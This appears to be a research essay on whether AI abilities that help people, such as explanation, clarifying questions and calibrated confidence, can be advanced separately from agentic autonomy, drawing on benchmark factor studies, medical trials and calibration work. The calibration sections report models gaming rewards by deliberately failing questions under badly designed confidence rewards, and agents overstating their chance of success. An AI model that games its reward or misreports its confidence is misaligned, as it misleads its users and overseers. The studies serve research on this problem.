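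Zhu then hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A single average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. The improvement was also at least as large for the eight other benchmarks. The table contains some information that a single number misses, but that information isn't specific to agentic work.

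In September 2026, other researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one axis to four and did find an agentic axis. The benchmarks that define it have models work through long tasks instead of answering questions. The other three axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than the one-axis version did.

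Much of that structure depends on assumptions. Only 6% of the table was filled, with about six scores for each model or group of people, and without further constraints repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and expected each new release in a model family to improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups and 18 small or old models differently on the agentic axis. The axis for older tests partly separates old data from new, because nobody had run its defining benchmarks on any model newer than mid-2024.

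Studies of this kind report different numbers of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor in 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and Zhu cites earlier studies that found three and eight. The number depends on the tests, the models and the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. A large general factor appears nearly every time. An agentic factor appears in some analyses, but it is either weak or depends on the analyst's choices.

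### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

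Whether the two groups depend on the same underlying ability matters a great deal for differential development. If they do, a project can make a model better at explaining drug interactions only by raising the ability that also lets it code on its own overnight. A funder who wants to help people without advancing autonomy would then have to work on propensities, interfaces, or rules about who may run a model unsupervised, rather than on capabilities.

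If the link between the two groups is contingent, a grant to help models ask better clarifying questions doesn't change their performance on long tasks. The funder can then improve the capabilities that help users without improving the ones that help autonomous agents, which is the separation hoped for in *Cyborgism*. Overall progress doesn't slow, though, because companies keep funding autonomy themselves.

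Epoch AI counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not invested as much. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments is also evidence for the contingent world, although such training might generalise well. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier suggests that the gap in mathematics has since closed. Either a rise in general ability or new investment in mathematics by Anthropic could explain this, so it is consistent with both accounts.

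The way developers train models suggests a mixture of shared and separate abilities, since pretraining improves many abilities at once, while reinforcement learning can target a particular kind of task. The answer may therefore differ from one ability to another. Work on explanation might draw on the shared part while work on calibration might not, and a funder couldn't determine this from a single figure for the general factor.

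### Good alone, poor with a partner

If a single ability determined performance on all tasks, a model that easily solves a problem alone should also be able to solve it with a partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in 32 models using simple mazes. Each maze was a six-by-six grid whose shortest path averaged seven to nine steps. In one solo condition, a model saw the whole maze and proposed a route. In the other, it received two partial maps that together showed the whole maze, which tested whether it could combine scattered information.

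In the collaborative condition, two copies of the same model each received one of the partial maps, with about half the cells hidden. They had to talk to each other and agree on every move. Davidson and colleagues did not set a format for the conversation. They ran 100 mazes per model, with a limit of 50 turns.

About half the models were nearly perfect when they worked alone and could see the full maze. Almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, some drastically.

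| Model | Mazes solved with its own copy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% |
| Grok 3 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| o3 | 66% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 97% |

Many failures occurred because the agents did not share a frame of reference. In one conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which look the same in both systems, so neither copy noticed at first. By contrast, o3 opened by describing its coordinate system and its part of the map, and asked for what it was missing. Two GPT-4.1 mini agents did substantially better when o3 wrote just the first message of their conversation.

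Some of the gap comes from measurement flaws. The software that read the answers caused the failures recorded for GPT-5, and the scoring didn't account for copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes splitting up to explore the maze separately. Those flaws can't explain a score of 1% for a model that can solve mazes alone. Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a distinct capability that current training neglects. Among people, too, skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at working alone.

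Establishing common ground resembles what a good explainer does for a reader, and asking for the missing half of the map is a clarifying question. Benchmarks that models take alone wouldn't measure either skill. However, no person took part in the mazes, and communicating well improved two unsupervised agents' work. The study therefore suggests that communicating well is separable from solving problems well, and that it can also help agents operate autonomously. GPT-5's near-perfect score suggests the gap may close as models become more capable in general. But the larger Grok 3 did far worse than Grok 3 mini, so capability alone doesn't explain the results.

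### Few benchmarks measure help to people

A principal component can only combine scores from the benchmarks included in the analysis. Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark that needed human evaluation or more than one turn of conversation, to keep the work automatic and affordable. This is reasonable for a study of 53 models, but it removes most of the benchmarks that could measure how well a model explains things or asks clarifying questions.

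The indices that the industry follows have a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists components that can be scored by software tests, answer-checking programs and model judges, such as changes to open-source code, command-line tasks and questions with known answers. One component, AA-Omniscience, does bear on calibration because it penalises confident mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the nine benchmarks Epoch began tracking in June covered agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. None of these benchmarks scores a person on a task attempted with the model's help.

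Adding one such measure wouldn't be enough to reveal a second factor. Suppose someone replaced one of Zhu's twelve benchmarks with a score for how well doctors do with each model's advice, and this score was uncorrelated with the other eleven. It would form a component with a variance of 1, well under the 1.57 or so that random data can produce, so the analyst would discard it as noise. Two such measures with a correlation of 0.5 between them would give 1.5, still too little. Three would give 2, and a second factor would appear. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a related point about studies that find different numbers of factors: the tests must first cover most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to achieve for people.

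The study of consultants and analysts described earlier gives some reason to expect that measures of help would rank models differently. People's graded work was about equally good whichever model they used, although the models' own work differed greatly. If a table of scores included those assisted grades, they would appear nearly unrelated to general capability. But when people do equally well with every model, the order of the models is mostly due to chance, which also produces correlations near zero. Researchers would need repeated measurements that agree with one another before they could call the result a separate human-facing ability.

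### Why correlations can't show what causes what

Even in a complete table, two abilities could rise together because of a common cause. Suppose model size accounts for 70% of the variance in how well models explain things and 70% of the variance in how well they code overnight, and the remaining variance in each has separate causes. The two abilities would then correlate at 0.7, about the level Epoch AI found across categories. Yet a project that improved explanation without changing the model's size would not improve coding.

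Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large public leaderboard was mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Developers rarely publish that number for the newest models, so Zhu used release date instead, which accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for the date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to 33 percentage points. The adjustment also removes some of the research effects a funder wants to know about, because newer models are better partly as a result of that research.

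Developers' choices are another common cause. Unlike people who take intelligence tests, language models are successive products designed to do better on the tests. If companies aim at coding and medical benchmarks in the same year, scores on both will rise together whether or not either ability helps the other. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a general factor that only summarises correlations from one that produces them, a distinction psychologists have long debated for human intelligence.

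A low correlation is just as hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the pretrained models they compared them with. If good calibration helps agents, but the most capable models also receive the most training that damages it, capability and calibration would look unrelated across models. A funder would then wrongly conclude that work on calibration has no effect on autonomy.

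The choice of models can also change the result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent safety benchmarks, found a correlation between capability and one safety measure of −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, although the uncertainty range for the second figure includes the first. Among models from the same developer, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others.

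Zhu notes that a leaderboard cannot provide the missing comparison between an older and a newer model tested under the same conditions at the same time. Testing the causal claim requires an even narrower comparison, between two versions of a model that differ in only one ability. Benchmark correlations can help researchers choose which abilities to test this way. Calibration error is a good candidate because it varied so independently of accuracy. Preference scores are a poor candidate because almost any improvement to a model could change them.

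## Explanation, and what users gain from what a model knows

Benchmark tables rarely include explanation, but several experiments have measured how much of a model's knowledge users gain by consulting it. In a medical trial with 1,298 people, participants gained little of it. Better explanation could therefore help users a great deal without adding to the model's knowledge, though parts of the same ability also help models that work alone.

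Suppose the patient on a blood thinner, instead of the doctor, asks a chatbot about antibiotics. A good explanation has to fit what the patient already knows, so it can't rely on the names of liver enzymes. It should also give reasons for its advice, for example that the antibiotic co-trimoxazole slows the body's breakdown of warfarin and so makes bleeding more likely. These reasons help the patient reject wrong advice. A patient who takes a different blood thinner would see "warfarin" and realise that the advice was for the wrong drug. They wouldn't have that clue if the explanation only made the advice sound convincing.

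Suiting an explanation to its reader can conflict with making it complete. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to establish a general rule, but an expert's grade is a poor substitute for testing whether a patient understood the answer.

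### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom had no medical training. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain a scenario and choose a course of action, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source it liked, mostly web searches. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The control group's results come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

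| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

People did worse at naming conditions with a chatbot than with a search engine. In the transcripts, according to heise online, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of cases. So roughly 22 to 30 percentage points were lost before the model answered, largely because users left out details it needed. At least another 30 points were lost after the model had named a relevant condition.

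Clarifying questions might prevent much of the first loss, in which users leave out details the model needs. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) recounts that one participant described severe stomach pains without saying where they were or how often they occurred, and the model suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones.

Better explanation should reduce the second loss. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that replies often combined good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. A reply that lists four illnesses without explaining which symptoms distinguish them may contain the right diagnosis without helping the reader identify it.

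The size of the gap depends partly on who writes the queries when the models are tested alone. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the models' solo result was somewhat misleading because people with relevant expertise had probably written the queries. Her objection weakens the comparison with 94.9%, but not the finding that something was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. Even by themselves, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so better explanation alone probably wouldn't have produced good decisions about when to call an ambulance.

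The participants also judged invented cases, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026) reports that the researchers inspected only 30 of the conversations by hand, so the reasons for failure are less certain than the scores. Even so, the models' results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how badly people would do. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on medical exam questions than people using them scored on the cases.

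### Newer models and better-informed users

All three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company's current models answer health questions much better than GPT-4o did, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The closest to a repeat is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It enrolled 6,360 people, who each read one of 48 cases, gave a first answer, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The team also tested four models alone and 33 physicians, so the design includes both baselines of the three-way comparison. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

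Other recent work tests newer models without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of this kind start too late, after somebody has turned a patient's complaint into a well-organised case. It cites an older study in which doctors who read the referral letter and took a history reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Much of the work is therefore already done when a chatbot receives the finished history.

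How much people gain also depends on what they already know. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students. Those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students apparently knew enough to recognise a diagnosis they could not have produced themselves.

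*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which practising physicians gained much less. The 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with a model and 74% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the unassisted group.

The medical trials show that whether an explanation is good depends on who reads it. They used different cases, models and scoring, so they can't establish that beginners can't use the explanation, experts ignore it, and people in the middle therefore gain most. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) supports the claim about beginners. In its learning experiment, people with very low prior knowledge got no obvious extra benefit from a language model, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask or how to spot an incomplete explanation.

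### Do explanations inform people or persuade them?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples at each stage. The measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

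People with AI outperformed people alone by *g* = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 70% of unassisted people. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by *g* = 0.35. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies, had found a similar gain of 0.64 over people alone and a similar shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two.

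Vaccaro and colleagues found that augmentation was larger when the AI alone was better than the person alone. It was also larger when the two divided the work into separate parts, the process feature they also linked to better synergy. Augmentation was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002), but they report no matching result for synergy.

These comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, so any difference linked to explanations may instead come from better models or more motivated participants. They also did not correct for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

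*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) as evidence that explanations do not always help users. In those experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

A calculation shows how this could fit with the meta-analysis. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 70.

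| What the model provides | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cases the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 60% | 60% | 54 |
| An explanation that persuades | 80% | 80% | 62 |
| An explanation that helps the person check | 80% | 40% | 74 |

The persuasive explanation raises the person's score by eight cases but doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. It can't raise the score above 70, which the person would reach by accepting all the advice. Only the explanation that helps them check the advice produces synergy. If the model were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, the persuasive explanation would lower the person's score from 46 to 38.

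Generative AI often outperforms the people in these studies, so persuasion alone could explain why explanations are associated with larger augmentation. To find out whether an explanation informs people, researchers need to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because an average assisted score can't distinguish informing people from persuading them.

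People may learn to use explanations more selectively with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations and statements of confidence give users extra clues about when to rely on the AI. But users can learn how useful those clues are only if they find out afterwards whether they or the AI was right. Someone in a one-off experiment without feedback has little chance to learn this.

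### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge the evidence even when they fully understand the model's reasons. Suppose a doctor bases a diagnosis on ten equally informative clues, and a model reaches the same diagnosis from three of those ten. The model's opinion adds no new evidence, so a doctor who treats it as independent support counts those three clues twice.

Kong and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions. They measure the person's evidence as τ<sub>H</sub> and the AI's as τ<sub>A</sub>, each proportional to the number of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who simply adds the two bodies of evidence is right with probability Φ(*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

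*r* = (τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>) / √(2(τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub> + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>)).

The term 2λτ<sub>A</sub> is the penalty for double-counting. With τ<sub>H</sub> = 1 and complete overlap, the formula gives these results.

| Clues the model has | Model alone | Doctor who adds both opinions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| One of the ten | 58.8% | 75.2% |
| Three of the ten | 65.1% | 74.8% |
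| All ten | 76.0% | 76.0% |

As the model goes from one clue to three, it becomes more accurate, but the doctor using it becomes less accurate. The effect is small, at less than half a point, and it reverses as the model gains more clues. In the formula, a person does worse with assistance than alone only if the AI is the weaker of the two and the overlap is high. If the model is much stronger than the person, the person does better with it than alone, but not as well as the model would by itself.

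Kong and colleagues then fitted their model to *ChatBench*, a dataset in which people answered exam questions before and after seeing a reply from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and people gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With so little trust, overlap would have to exceed about 0.86 before double-counting could make them worse off than working alone. The data also ruled out the assumption that people ignored overlap completely. Double-counting is possible in principle, but it wasn't the main problem in this study.

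Trusting the model too little was a larger problem. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A statistical rule that followed it about 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls automatic endorsement the dominant failure of human-AI teams. Part of the difference may be that ChatBench participants in this analysis had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which probably made them less willing to switch.

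With the weaker Llama model, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. The rule used only the person's confidence and the model's accuracy on each question, whereas the participants could read the model's reply. Kong and colleagues infer that the participants judged the model's reasoning and rejected some bad answers. They didn't test this by removing the reasoning, but the result is the best sign in these studies that people can use a model's reasons to catch its errors.

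The mathematical model also suggests that a developer could help users, with little effect on autonomy, by training an AI model to supply the evidence its users tend to lack. If the AI model replaced clues its users already had with equally informative new ones, the assisted score would rise and the solo score would stay the same. Nobody has yet shown that such training works in practice.

### Skill at working with a model

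The assisted score depends partly on the user. Riedl and Weidmann modeled the chance of a right answer using the question's difficulty and the person's ability, and gave each participant separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. This model predicted answers better than one with a single ability per person, by about five times the standard error of the difference.

People who were good at inferring what others know and think, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better than others when working with AI but not when working alone. When a person's attention to the AI's perspective rose or fell during the study, the quality of the AI's replies changed too. Copying the AI's answers doesn't explain these results well, because people who gained more on problems the AI could solve by itself also tended to gain more on problems it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80, according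 to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*.

The same analysis estimates that people at the bottom of the theory-of-mind scale get no benefit from AI, but this finding is weak because the uncertainty range runs from a substantial loss to a substantial gain. The broader result still matters to funders because teaching people to use models better can raise their AI-assisted scores without changing the models.

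A model might also need to work out what its user knows, but training it on theory-of-mind tests may not be enough. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) compared test results with performance on nine interactive tasks and found a gap between improving on the tests and being more useful in conversation.

Explanation can also help a person handle the next case alone, a benefit that scores measured with assistance don't capture. Assistance without understanding may make people worse at working alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their hospitals introduced AI that helps find growths, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of unaided examinations, down from 28.4% before. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so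 the decline may not reflect lost skill.

### Does explanation help agents?

Producing reasons helps models that work alone. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on common-sense questions, then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. It then answered 68.8% of new questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for a version trained on answers alone. In a second variant, they also gave the model the correct answers to questions it had missed and asked it to justify each one. Adding those justifications to the training data raised its score on new questions to 72.5%.

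Notes that a model writes to itself can also help. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) had a model attempt a programming problem, test its program, and write down why it had failed before trying again. On 50 hard problems, the model solved 60% with tests alone and 68% with both tests and notes, a difference of only four problems. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and developers have since built written reasoning into ordinary training, so adding more may now help less.

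Explanation also matters when agents share work. In the maze experiment, a clear opening message from a stronger model helped two weaker agents.

None of these studies tested whether people understood what the model wrote. *STaR* kept a justification if it led to the right answer, even if it was confusing to read. A model could get much better at producing such justifications and still confuse an Oxford participant with a list of possible illnesses.

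Human users and agents also need different information from an explanation. An agent briefing a copy of itself shares all of the copy's general knowledge, so it needs to pass on details of the situation, such as which files it changed, what it tried and what failed. A patient usually knows their own situation better than the model does but lacks the medical background. Pointing out which symptom separates two illnesses would help either reader, while choosing familiar words and judging how much a worried person can take in mainly help the patient.

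### How asymmetric explanation is

The ability to explain things to a person who knows less than the model probably helps human users considerably more than it helps autonomous agents. In the Oxford trial, the models produced a relevant condition in at least 65% of cases, but participants gave one in under 34.5%. Closing that gap would almost double the participants' score without adding to the models' medical knowledge. The models alone already scored 94.9%, which left little room for improvement. A fair test of whether better explanation also improves solo performance would need cases that the model often gets wrong alone.

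Producing sound reasons favors human users much less, because it also helps a model solve problems, learn from failed attempts and brief other agents. A grant for "better explanations" could fund a project that rewards a model when lay readers reach the right decision and reject its errors, which should mainly help people. It could also fund one that rewards the model for writing justifications that lead to correct answers, which should also raise the model's score when it works alone.

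There is fairly strong evidence, mostly from older models, that models' knowledge often fails to reach users, but the evidence about spillover is weak. No study described here improved a model's explanations for lay readers while holding its knowledge fixed, then measured both how much it helped users and how well it worked alone. Training a model to explain to beginners might teach it to organise its knowledge in a way that also helps it work alone, much as writing justifications did in *STaR*. Until such a study exists, a reasonable guess is that the spillover ratio for this kind of explanation is below 1 but not near zero.

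## Calibrated uncertainty

A patient who understands a model's advice still has to decide whether to rely on it. Advice with a 99% chance of being right may be safe to follow, while advice with a 60% chance is worth checking with a pharmacist. A model that repairs a program overnight also has to decide whether to rely on its own work. Good confidence estimates help in both cases, and agents can already use them to get more done without supervision. The parts of this capability that mainly help people are how a model expresses its uncertainty and how readers respond to it.

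### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, and 80% of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 50, and 60% of those are right.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. Real models produce many confidence levels, so researchers usually sort the answers into ten confidence bands first.

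The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a share *p* of the answers given confidence *c* are right, their average squared error is

*p*(1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sup>2</sup> = (*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*).

The calibration term, (*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence. The refinement term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the error that remains when the confidence is exactly right. It is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong.

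| Answers | Confidence | Share right | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.005 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is 0.205, and perfect calibration would lower it only to 0.20. Most of the score therefore reflects accuracy, which is why the Brier score tracked accuracy closely in the benchmark data while calibration error did not.

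A perfectly calibrated model can still be unhelpful. The model in the table is right 70% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 70%, its calibration error would be zero, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that always states 70%, 0.62 for the model in the table, and 1 for a perfect ranking.

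### One threshold for people and agents

Suppose acting on a right answer gains 10 and acting on a wrong one loses 90. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected result is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 90, which is positive only when *p* is above 90%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. In this example, a doctor would prescribe, and a coding agent would apply a repair, only when *p* is above 90%. Otherwise, the doctor would check the answer, and the agent would try again or stop.

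Now suppose a well-calibrated model gives 50 answers a confidence of 95% and another 50 a confidence of 60%. Acting only on the first group gains 250 in expectation, while acting on all 100 loses 1,250. If the model had wrongly given every answer 95%, the doctor and the agent would both have followed the rule and acted on all 100, so correcting the overconfidence is worth the same to each of them.

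Human users and autonomous agents can have different confidence thresholds for acting when they can check an answer first. Suppose a check always catches a mistake. If the burden of checking is 3% of the harm from a mistake, checking is better than acting immediately whenever confidence is below about 97%. If the burden is only 0.3%, checking is better below about 99.7%. An agent that can test a repair in seconds should therefore check more often than a doctor who has to call a specialist, although both are making the same calculation.

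### Why models guess confidently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces much of language models' overconfidence to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

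They propose penalising errors and telling the model the penalty. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, the same as in the doctor's case. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried equivalent scoring rules on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still answered too many. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

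They also had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers conflicted. This reduced errors but lowered ordinary accuracy, which would discourage a developer who chooses methods by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The method works without a human reader because the model compares its own answers.

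### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RLCR, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states exactly *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

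The point for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of zero, at both *p* = 1 and *p* = 0. A model that cannot be certain of the right answer can then get the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they rewarded a small Qwen model only for its Brier score, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also kept the point for correctness but doubled the confidence penalty. The expected reward is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative below 50%, so a model gains by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. On reading questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy on the hardest group was 9.6% with the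 doubled penalty, 20.3% with the ordinary penalty and 21.0% when they rewarded correctness alone. The doubled penalty did little harm on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so the formula can't be used to predict how much a bad reward will reduce accuracy.

Even a sound reward can reduce accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares RLCR with a method that asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, the method penalises a mismatch between the two ratings. When the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning.

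| Study, model and test | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 |
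| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, mathematics | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 |

In three of the four comparisons, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than seven points. These are small models, and the larger models that companies sell may respond differently.

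Better confidence estimates can also make a model more accurate when it works without human help. Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model answer each question several times and took a vote among the answers, weighting each by the model's own confidence in it. Across seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate on average than a simple majority vote.

### Agents' predictions of their own success

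Most of these experiments scored confidence in a single answer, but an agent working on a long task needs to estimate whether the whole attempt will succeed.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished code and estimated the chance it was correct. This reviewer could inspect files but not run tests.

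| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers were also bad at telling good code from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Agents that saw only the task and the original code scored slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, although 100 tasks are too few to establish a difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is.

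Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for correct and incorrect code. Applying a standard statistical correction to the original estimates instead reduced the error to 0.01. Such a correction adjusts each stated confidence to better match past results, but leaves the ranking of the estimates unchanged. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), a simple separate model that used features of the agent's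 entire run improved both calibration and ranking across eight benchmarks.

Agents can tell their successful attempts from their failed ones much better once they have finished than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that took up to 80 searches and page visits. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of attempts succeeded, and the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, was at most about 0.60. At the end, average confidence was 65% and the AUROC was 0.85.

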